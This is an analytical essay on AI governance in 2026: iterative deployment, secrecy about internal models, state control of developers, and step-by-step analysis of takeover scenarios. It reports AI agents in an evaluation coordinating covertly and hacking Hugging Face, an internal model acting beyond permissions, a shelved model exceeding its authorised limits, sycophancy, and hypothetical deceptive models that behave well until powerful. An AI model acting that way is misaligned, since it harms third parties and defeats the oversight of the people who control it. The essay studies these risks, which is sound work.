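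The fault could also have affected many people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had led only one in ten thousand of them to do something harmful, that would have been 50,000 people. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, told Nolan that gradual release can expose the public to harmful behaviour before anyone has dealt with it. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, said the method works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly. A rollback is easy when the previous model is almost the same, but customers may refuse to give up a new model that does far more than the old one.

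Whether developers correct faults in time depends partly on what it costs them. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that more powerful systems will often take longer to evaluate and align, which means giving up immediate profit. It also admitted being slow to act on some misuse because it had no policy covering it.

Society has adapted, but more slowly than new models have come out. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI released both GPT-4 and GPT-5 in between. Legislators would probably have taken even longer if the technology had stayed in a laboratory.

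### Faults a model could hide

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, commented on a draft of Altman's 2023 plan. He welcomed its promises of caution, but he didn't think that continuously deploying weak systems would help with the problems he expected, which humanity would get only one try at solving. He expected sharp changes however gradually OpenAI released its products. He also suspected that the policy was a rationalisation for doing the exciting work of making AI more capable. In the draft, Altman wrote of avoiding a "one shot to get it right" scenario. In the published version, he promises only to minimise such scenarios.

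Soares pointed out that a developer can learn from a model without releasing it, for instance by studying how it works inside. He thought that if capabilities stopped advancing, researchers would have many years of useful safety work on the systems they already had.

The hardest case for iterative deployment is a model that has goals its developers didn't intend and understands that they would retrain it if they knew. Its best strategy is to behave well until it has enough power to pursue those goals. Every year of good behaviour would persuade people to trust it and its successors with more.

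Statistics don't help much here. If a fault hasn't appeared in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. A hundred million good conversations would put the rate below about three in a hundred million, but only for conversations like those in the sample. If the model would misbehave only when it could succeed, and has never had the chance, the sample contains no relevant trials.

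OpenAI has an answer if abilities grow gradually. A model may start trying to deceive people before it is good at it, and its clumsy attempts would then expose it. This is a reasonable hope, especially if the steps between models are small. But developers would have to treat a clumsy attempt as a warning about models in general. If they just train that model until the attempts stop, they might only teach it to hide them better.

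### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was evaluating how well the agents could hack, and had meant to isolate them from one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

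The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026).

All of this happened before any public release. Iterative deployment is based on the assumption that a model first reaches the outside world when the company launches it, starting with a small group of users if the company is careful. This model reached the outside world by itself, during a test meant to show how dangerous it was. A more gradual release could not have prevented that, and the company would have needed better isolation and monitoring from the first day it ran the agents.

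The early failure was small in the way that matters most, because the agents took over nothing of lasting importance and OpenAI could stop them. It also taught the kind of lesson that iterative deployment is meant to produce. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood all published reports on it on 26 August. A closed government project might have had the same accident, but it would have had strong reasons to keep the lessons secret.

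### When only the company has the model

After training a model, a company needs time to test it, make it cheaper to run and turn it into a product, but its own engineers can start using it at once. In a statement reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. At $5 an hour per agent, that would keep five agents working around the clock. In the same statement, OpenAI admitted that it didn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself.

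When a company uses a model internally before releasing it, its staff have better tools than anyone else and know more about what AI can do. The size of both advantages depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model three months ahead of the public one can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(3/4)), and a model nine months ahead can handle tasks nearly five times as long (2^(9/4)). If internal agents speed up the research, the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability.

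In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. Two months later, it disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that staff using the model had seen it get around restrictions and act without permission. OpenAI had paused access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. When the company re-ran some of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions minor and let some staff use the model again.

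OpenAI described this as iterative deployment, and the term fits what happened inside the company. A small group used the model and found faults that the tests had missed, and the company corrected them before giving anyone else access. But Altman's 2023 plan was also meant to give everyone else time to adapt. When only employees can use a model, outsiders learn only what the company decides to publish. In this case they heard about the mathematics in May and the misbehaviour in July.

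OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day it worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. It wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. That statement may be accurate, because it concerned one model in ordinary internal use, while the attack came from agents in an evaluation. Still, anyone relying on the post that morning would have had a rather incomplete picture of how well OpenAI could control its unreleased models.

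### Openness and the race

The standard academic treatment of these trade-offs is Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom mostly uses "openness" to mean that developers promptly publish their code, algorithms and ideas. He asks how this would affect the control problem (getting an advanced AI to do what its designers intend) and the political problem (getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good).

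His main worry was that openness would narrow the gap between competitors. Suppose that a safety mechanism takes six more months to build once the AI works. A developer with a year's lead could wait for it and still finish first, but with only a month's lead, waiting would let somebody less careful overtake. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With enough competitors close behind, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards.

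In favor of openness, Bostrom thought that outsiders might help more with safety than with performance. A developer soon finds out if its AI doesn't work, but can go on wrongly believing that it is safe, so safety research gains more from people who don't share the developer's hopes. He also expected openness to make it less likely that a small group would keep the benefits of AI for itself. He was less convinced that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, because they might all have the same flaw if developers copied one another's designs.

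Openness may also change who builds the first AGI. If every project has to make all the discoveries itself, a group twice as large has more than twice the chance of winning. If everybody shares their ideas and only one final insight is missing, the larger group's chance is only about twice as large, which is much better for a small team. But if hardware is what's missing, free access to the algorithms makes computing power decisive, and rich companies and states have the most of it. Commercial scaling so far looks much more like the hardware case.

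Selling access to a model is a narrower kind of openness than the one Bostrom mostly analysed. A company that keeps its code and weights private still shows rivals what is possible, and they may train on its model's answers, but they don't get its methods, which limits the damage to its lead. Selling access also gives the public some of the foresight Bostrom wanted, provided the models on sale aren't far behind those the company uses internally. He favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans, which a company can allow without publishing any code.

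### Kokotajlo's argument about secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed that the public typically heard about a new capability three to nine months after it first existed at a leading company. He predicted that, by default, a company would keep AGI secret for longer than that while using it to automate its research and quickly build something even more powerful.

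Kokotajlo expected a company's leaders to fear a public backlash and a harder race with competitors, and privately also to fear that someone would shut them down. Keeping AGI secret would be easier than keeping earlier corporate secrets, because AI would do much of the research and fewer people would have to know. The leaders would probably tell the White House, because a president who learned about the project from a whistleblower might stop it, while one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. He thought a company could hardly hide AGI, however, if it had to learn from millions of customers as it went along.

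Only a few dozen people would then have to find out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI with the wrong goals and leaders who believed it had the right ones. If they got the goals right, those few people would have enormous power, and even well-meaning ones might abuse it.

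Kokotajlo used to share Bostrom's worry that openness would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would learn of a secret AGI anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb than Congress did. He proposed that companies keep the weights private but publish how well their internal models score, let at least ten thousand outside researchers use those models under close monitoring, and explain publicly why they think their systems are safe. He expected this to put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into checking the models.

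One reader objected that China wasn't the only competitor. American companies spy on one another less than the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, the reader argued, so they might learn a lot from the proposals, including which research was worth copying. Another replied that people in the industry mostly know what their rivals are doing, and that secrecy mainly keeps the information from outsiders, who can dismiss rumours as hype. If that is right, publishing harms a company less than it seems to.

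Another critic argued that publicity wouldn't spread power, because whoever chooses the AI's goals will hold it, whether that is the company or a president who takes over after hearing the news. The critic added that no existing procedure would let humanity as a whole choose those goals. This is a good objection to the hope that transparency would produce a fair outcome. It is a weaker objection to the claim that more people should check the AI for faults, since they could do that without controlling it.

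One reader doubted that secrecy would be worth much, because everybody already knew what AI companies were working on, such as longer tasks and fewer errors. But that knowledge wouldn't tell them whether a company had succeeded. Another reader thought that an AI with bad goals would prefer secrecy and encourage its owners to keep quiet. A company that relied on such an AI for advice about when to announce AGI might then be told repeatedly to wait.

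### Checking the gap against dates

Kokotajlo's guess is about announcements, but a company can announce a model long before customers can use it. Recent cases suggest treating announcement and customer access separately.

| Model | Already existed by | Public heard of it | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026, for a model of the same class |
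| OpenAI's mathematics model | May 2026 | May 2026 | None by 20 July 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | September 2026 | Planned for October 2026, then shelved |

GPT-4 fits the guess well. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, then announced and released it seven months later. The other three models existed for some unknown time before the dates in the first column, so their true gaps are longer than those in the table.

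Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted maintainers of important software to fix as many as possible before attackers had a similar model. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, so the model existed at least a month before the public heard about it and at least three months before the public could use anything like it.

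Anthropic made this decision itself and presumably lost some sales as a result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that commercial developers always sell whatever they have. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it might one day limit a model to trusted users, or release only the technologies a model had developed and not the model itself. It did something like the latter in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, 2026: *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

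GPT-6.1 Astra was to be the next version of OpenAI's flagship model. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The tests found this serious fault before customers could, but shelving a release doesn't delete the model or by itself stop employees from using it. OpenAI had separately said that month that it was pausing most tool use by its most capable models.

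The guess of three to nine months looks a bit long for announcements in 2026. Companies want investors, customers and recruits to know how good their models are, and solving a famous conjecture is good advertising. For general release, the guess looks about right or even short. However, the table includes only models that the public has heard of. It would omit any model that a company had successfully hidden for a year, so the evidence is biased towards short gaps.

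None of these models was AGI. Kokotajlo expected secrecy to increase with the stakes, because leaders would have more to fear from the public and less need for its money. The motive to advertise would also weaken, since a company whose AI could do its research might not be looking for recruits. The cases of 2026 show that companies don't currently keep everything secret for long, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do with AGI.

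### What the law requires companies to reveal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies' internal use of their own models. It applies most fully to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage the risk of catastrophe from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

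The public doesn't see those summaries. The law requires a company to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to outsiders. A company could train a model, use it for research and replace it with a better one without publishing anything specific about it. With a three-month schedule, even the state might hear about the model only after the company had stopped using it.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so a similar attack would have to qualify under the deception clause, and a company's lawyers could dispute much of that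 clause's wording.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act imposes most of its duties for general-purpose models when a company places them on the market. Its preamble excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights in the EU. It is unclear whether using a model to help design next year's product would count as essential to providing that product.

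Kokotajlo asked for a public record of how capable the best internal models are and access for thousands of outside researchers, but no state or EU rule requires this. California's revenue threshold can also exempt the kind of developer he worried about. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing, so it would not have to send the state summaries of internal risk even if it trained the most capable model in the world. The California law would not bind a project run by the federal government either.

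## Government control over privately built models

In 2026 the US federal government repeatedly intervened in who could use the models that companies had built, but it didn't build its own AGI. Some people saw these interventions as the start of the national project that earlier writers had predicted, while others saw them as ordinary, if rather messy, regulation. Separating the roles a state can take helps to tell which they were.

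### Four roles for a state

| Role | What the state can do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Choose the managers, set the goals and share the profits | Voting shares, board seats, a veto in the company's charter, or public money for the state's own training runs |
| Customer | Buy the use of a model and bargain over the terms | Contracts, payments and agreed terms of use |
| Controller of access | Decide who may use a model, and when | Legal orders, licences and lists of cleared users |
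| Supervisor of safety | Inspect a developer's tests and safeguards, and make it fix them | A right of inspection, penalties, or a release stopped because a model failed a test |

The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control an owner has. The US government took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel pays no dividends but lets the government veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad.

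A national AGI project requires the state to direct the research. Only an owner has that power automatically, though a customer can come close if it is the supplier's only buyer, as a navy is for a shipyard that builds only submarines. Frontier developers have millions of other customers, so buying from them would not give a government the same control.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

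In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It prohibited the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of Claude, and the company refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March. His department then ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products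 within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Hegseth relied on two laws. One applies when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a product. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that it didn't cover a company enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith. The other applies when "any person" might manipulate a product's design or operation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under that law by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, and that the law didn't require a bad motive.

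The appeals court's reasoning could affect other developers, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. A future secretary would still have to find that the risk was significant and that no milder measure was reasonably available. But a company that builds its safety rules into a model now has to consider that the Pentagon may treat those rules as a defect.

The Pentagon had less power over Anthropic than its size suggests. By the summer, Anthropic's reported annualised revenue was more than 300 times the contract's total value. The company kept its two limits, lost the business and later released stronger models. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have changed the limits without going to court.

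### The June executive order

Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Mythos Preview made officials more interested in what unreleased models could do. Google, Microsoft and others agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, intended to turn such agreements into a system.

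Under the order, officials have 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order doesn't authorise the government to require a licence or permit to release a model.

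An earlier draft, which Trump had declined to sign in May, allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Before that draft, some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that decides whether a drug may go on sale. Both the draft and the signed order ruled this out, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

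The order gives the government an early look at dangerous hacking tools, but it would be a weak way to supervise AGI. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that excelled at AI research but was mediocre at hacking might fall below it. The 30 days also come before the developer shares the model with outside partners, a point that a company keeping the model for its own researchers would never reach. Such a company could still choose to consult the government during development.

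RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to general-purpose models, but its legal powers are published. Under the American order, only a small circle of officials can see the criterion a model has to meet. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a public list of hacking tests would help people train models to pass or evade them. But the secrecy also makes it hard for a company to argue that officials have misjudged whether its model meets the criterion.

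### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company an export-control directive. The directive, as quoted by RUSI, required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including its own foreign employees.

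Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its customers were foreign nationals, so it cut everyone off. Forrest (2026) notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that the company had just extended access to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries, many of which presumably wanted the model to find flaws in their own software. The government cited national security and disagreed with Anthropic over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Both models were still offline when Forrest's article appeared on 30 June. 9to5Mac reported the release of a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*.

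The letter was the government's clearest use of control over access, and it required no new law or stake in the company. It took a leading commercial model off the market within days of its launch. Unusually, it also restricted who inside the company could use a model. American employees kept their access, so Anthropic could still use the models in its research.

The letter worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. Forrest points out that such orders are much less useful once a developer has published a model's weights, since anyone may already have a copy. A government that wants to be able to withdraw dangerous models therefore has a reason to prefer companies that keep their weights private.

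### A guest list for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI was about to release its strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the administration asked it to stagger the launch. The preview began on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent customers' names to the government and got feedback on them.

Their article describes the first users as customers whom the government had approved. OpenAI said only that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". A company can share a list without asking permission, so the two descriptions differ on whether the government had a veto. Even without a veto, it would have been risky for OpenAI to ignore a government objection two weeks after Anthropic's letter.

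OpenAI said it didn't want this sort of process to become the "long-term default". It released Sol publicly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. The delay probably did the company little harm, and it could use the time for more testing. OpenAI also said Sol hadn't crossed the company's threshold for critical cyber capability. In tests against Firefox and Chrome, the model had found the beginnings of an attack but hadn't produced one that worked.

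Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Fortune that the country now had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". They have a good case, because officials could delay a product without publishing a standard, and the company had no obvious way to appeal. A formal licensing law might be stricter, but developers could at least read its requirements before training a model.

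### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's main attempt at safety supervision came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's new name for AI). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking or getting into other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

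The accord is voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, met officials on 3 December to set dates. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance.

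If the companies keep these promises, outsiders will examine some systems that only employees now see. But each company hires its own auditor, and a company that ignored a bad audit would break a promise to the president rather than a law. Safety inspectors usually have more power than this, and an aviation regulator, for example, can ground an aircraft regardless of what its manufacturer promised.

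On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee of officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the government's personnel office. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that they have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. They will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and other failures, and how to respond better under existing powers.

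Clayton seems to think that speed is itself a form of safety. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", especially because of America's adversaries. This view makes his committee less likely to recommend slowing the companies down, whatever it finds about their safeguards.

Two further steps in November changed less than their names suggest. The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its investigations and prosecutions and to act as its contact with Clayton's group (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but its programmes and partnerships continue as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

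### What the government builds itself

The closest thing to an official American AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that grew out of the wartime project, and it is to connect their supercomputers, scientific data and robotic equipment in one system. Researchers will use the system to train scientific models and build AI agents that can suggest and test hypotheses.

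The subjects include nuclear fusion, new materials and biotechnology. A model that predicts how plasma behaves in a reactor could be very valuable without being able to do unrelated tasks, such as reading a contract. For general-purpose models, the department turned to the companies. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Running at full scale for a hundred days, it could perform more than the 3.5 × 10^26 operations estimated earlier for the same number of older chips. That would be enough to train a large general model, if the government had the researchers to design one and was willing to keep thousands of scientists waiting for the machine. The department is building Solstice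 with Nvidia and the cloud-computing company Oracle, and industry is paying part of the cost.

The Department of Energy announced about $320 million for AI work under the Genesis Mission in December 2025, less than 0.05% of what the four biggest technology companies planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The department's laboratories have other budgets, so this figure understates the whole effort, but not by enough for it to rival the frontier developers. The mission is also a poor match for a secret project because the government announced it publicly and gave it a website.

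### The state's part in Chinese AI

The Chinese state's best-documented role is controlling public access to AI. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The state also owns part of some developers. A state-linked firm bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and gained a board seat, and city governments' funds have invested in Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. In 2025 a national AI investment fund started with about 60 billion yuan (some $8 billion). The evidence of DeepSeek's ties to the state is much weaker. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. Procurement records show military interest in its models, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an army could use them without the company's help.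 Public records don't show the state directing research at DeepSeek or secretly planning to merge the leading developers, though some American advocates of a national project treat both as likely.

### Was this the forecast national project?

Much in these events can be read as support for Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast. He expected companies to cooperate "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and OpenAI's preview for cleared customers fits that description well. RUSI makes a similar point about the June order, arguing that after the directive to Anthropic, companies know the government can command what it now requests. The intelligence chief leads the new task force. According to Forrest, Trump also signed a national security memorandum on 5 June to speed up the development and use of AI for national security.

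The government has also become much more willing to own stakes in companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported that figure in December, citing the Cato Institute's count. Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In November he said of Nvidia, "maybe I should do it", according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026). Nvidia's board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, allegedly after heavy White House lobbying. If so, the administration influenced who runs the most important supplier of AI chips without owning any of it.

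On the other hand, governments have long controlled what private industries may sell and to whom. American companies need permission to export fighter aircraft, and for decades they needed it to export strong encryption software. That control didn't mean the government was secretly writing the software. In 2026 the government influenced when customers got Sol and whether they could keep Fable 5, but it didn't choose how OpenAI or Anthropic trained their next models. It also lost one of its two court cases against Anthropic. The companies hadn't merged either, since six separate ones attended the December meeting at the White House.

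The second interpretation fits the record better. The state bought models and controlled access to them, but it had only a weak role in supervising safety and no known stake in the leading independent developers. A law paying for frontier training runs, a government veto in OpenAI's charter or an order moving researchers to a secure site would be strong evidence of a change. Another delayed launch would not be strong evidence, because a government that fears hackers would delay launches whether or not it wanted to own the developer.

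The government's powers over access to models could make a later takeover easier. Officials now know the companies' security staff, have begun testing unreleased models and have learned how quickly a company obeys an export directive. If a model frightened them, they would be much better prepared to take over than they were in 2024.

### Should the state own the developers?

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that the government should take over the AI companies. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says that a few oligarchs can't be trusted with it. He points to an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% but still works there. Outsiders can't see into the laboratories, so they can't tell whether such people are building something that could cause human extinction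 or just saying so to attract investors.

Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. It would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal, and victims could still sue. His complaint about secrecy is stronger, but public ownership wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. The government classified its own test for dangerous models, and it could also classify the rest of a nationalised laboratory's work.

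Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had made the opposite case in June. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he objects both to "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and to a "soft" kind based on equity stakes or shared profits. He thinks people discover which ideas work through competition. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support, and politics would influence their choices. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

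Thierer's argument is persuasive for most uses of AI. If officials back the wrong customer-service chatbot, a competitor can offer a better one. The argument is less persuasive for the danger of losing control of AI, because competition may favor the developer that does the least testing, and nobody gets to try again after a disaster. A single state laboratory would end the race between domestic developers, though officials who think like Clayton would still be racing China.

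The soft kind has unusual supporters. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. Sam Altman has floated the idea that the leading companies each give a 5% stake to a government fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). With ordinary voting rights, a 5% stake would give the public some of the profits but very little control. It could also be a cheap way for a company to gain favor in government.

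A stake of any size gives the regulator an interest in the company's success. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a referee shouldn't have a stake in the teams. Under the 50% stake Sanders proposed, the public would bear half the loss in value whenever inspectors held back a profitable model. The government could also favour companies it partly owned when it awarded contracts or approved customers for a preview.

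Full nationalisation avoids favouritism between companies, but it is expensive. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, and the leading developers would cost many times the roughly $10 billion it had committed to all its stakes by February. Many of the best researchers might also leave, since buying a company doesn't oblige its employees to stay.

Bostrom proposed a different kind of shared ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more private companies would build AGI under rules set by their host government, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies. He compared this model with a national project like the Manhattan Project, a joint laboratory like CERN (the European physics centre), and an international body like Intelsat, which once ran much of the world's satellite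 communication.

He conceded that his model was far from perfect, but thought it would include more of the world than a Manhattan Project and would be easier to set up than a new international body. Companies, shares and courts already exist, which matters if AGI is only a few years away. Foreign governments that expected a share of the profits might also have less reason to sabotage the project or race against it.

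The events of 2026 show that this plan leaves foreign shareholders exposed to decisions by the US government. In June, a German pension fund with shares in Anthropic would have had a claim on the company's profits, but the fund's staff couldn't have used Fable 5. The US government can also block foreign investments on security grounds, and it could nationalise the company just as the profits became enormous. Foreign shareholders would need some protection against the host government, perhaps a treaty. People with no savings would need their governments to buy shares for them, and many of those governments are also poor.

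## Takeover scenarios that needed a small or hidden builder

Many stories about AI taking over the world assumed a developer quite unlike today's. An analyst can test whether such a story still works by writing it as a chain of steps, each of which needs the steps before it, and then changing one feature of the builder at a time (its owner, headcount, capital, secrecy or record of earlier releases). Changing everything at once would hide the reason for a failure. After each change, the analyst marks each step as broken if it can no longer happen, weakened if it needs more luck or an extra assumption, or unaffected if the change makes no difference.

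A scenario can't happen as written if one of its steps is impossible, and it can become almost as unlikely if several steps become less likely. If a scenario has six steps, each with a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 53% chance (0.9^6). If a change of builder halves the chance of three steps, the total falls below 7%.

A scenario may fail this test while the danger behind it remains, because a step that doesn't work can often be replaced with one that does. Rivals need separate treatment because they aren't strictly a feature of the builder. But a company that sells its products and uses the same methods as the rest of its industry nearly always has rivals, while an isolated developer with a unique design may not.

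### A seed AI in the basement

The basement story has six steps:

1. A small team gets enough hardware to build and run a seed AI.
2. It finds a design that works before anybody else does.
3. The program improves itself from below human level to far above it within days.
4. Nobody outside stops it during those days.
5. No other AI is strong enough to resist it afterwards.
6. It has goals its makers didn't intend, and it takes lasting control.

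With present methods, the team in this scenario could not get enough hardware. Epoch AI estimates, rather speculatively, that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations. A thousand gaming cards of the kind Byrnes had in mind, running at full speed, would take about 190 years to perform that many operations.

The price of matching a given model does fall over time. In the same data, the estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is 5.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly a ninetieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out six months later and scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. At the rental price and efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, that much computing would cost about $12 million. A start-up could raise that, but its model would be some months behind the leaders and would not be an AGI.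 The step still fails for a small team that wants to be first, unless somebody finds the cheap brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects.

Giving the builder more money fixes the first step but makes the leap to superintelligence harder in one respect. Yudkowsky's AI started on a thousand processors and could multiply its hardware many times over by taking over other people's computers. An AI that starts on 200,000 of the best chips would need 200 million to grow a thousandfold. Nobody has made that many, so it would have to get most of its improvement from better software. Whether software can improve that fast doesn't depend on who owns it, so the rest of this step is unaffected.

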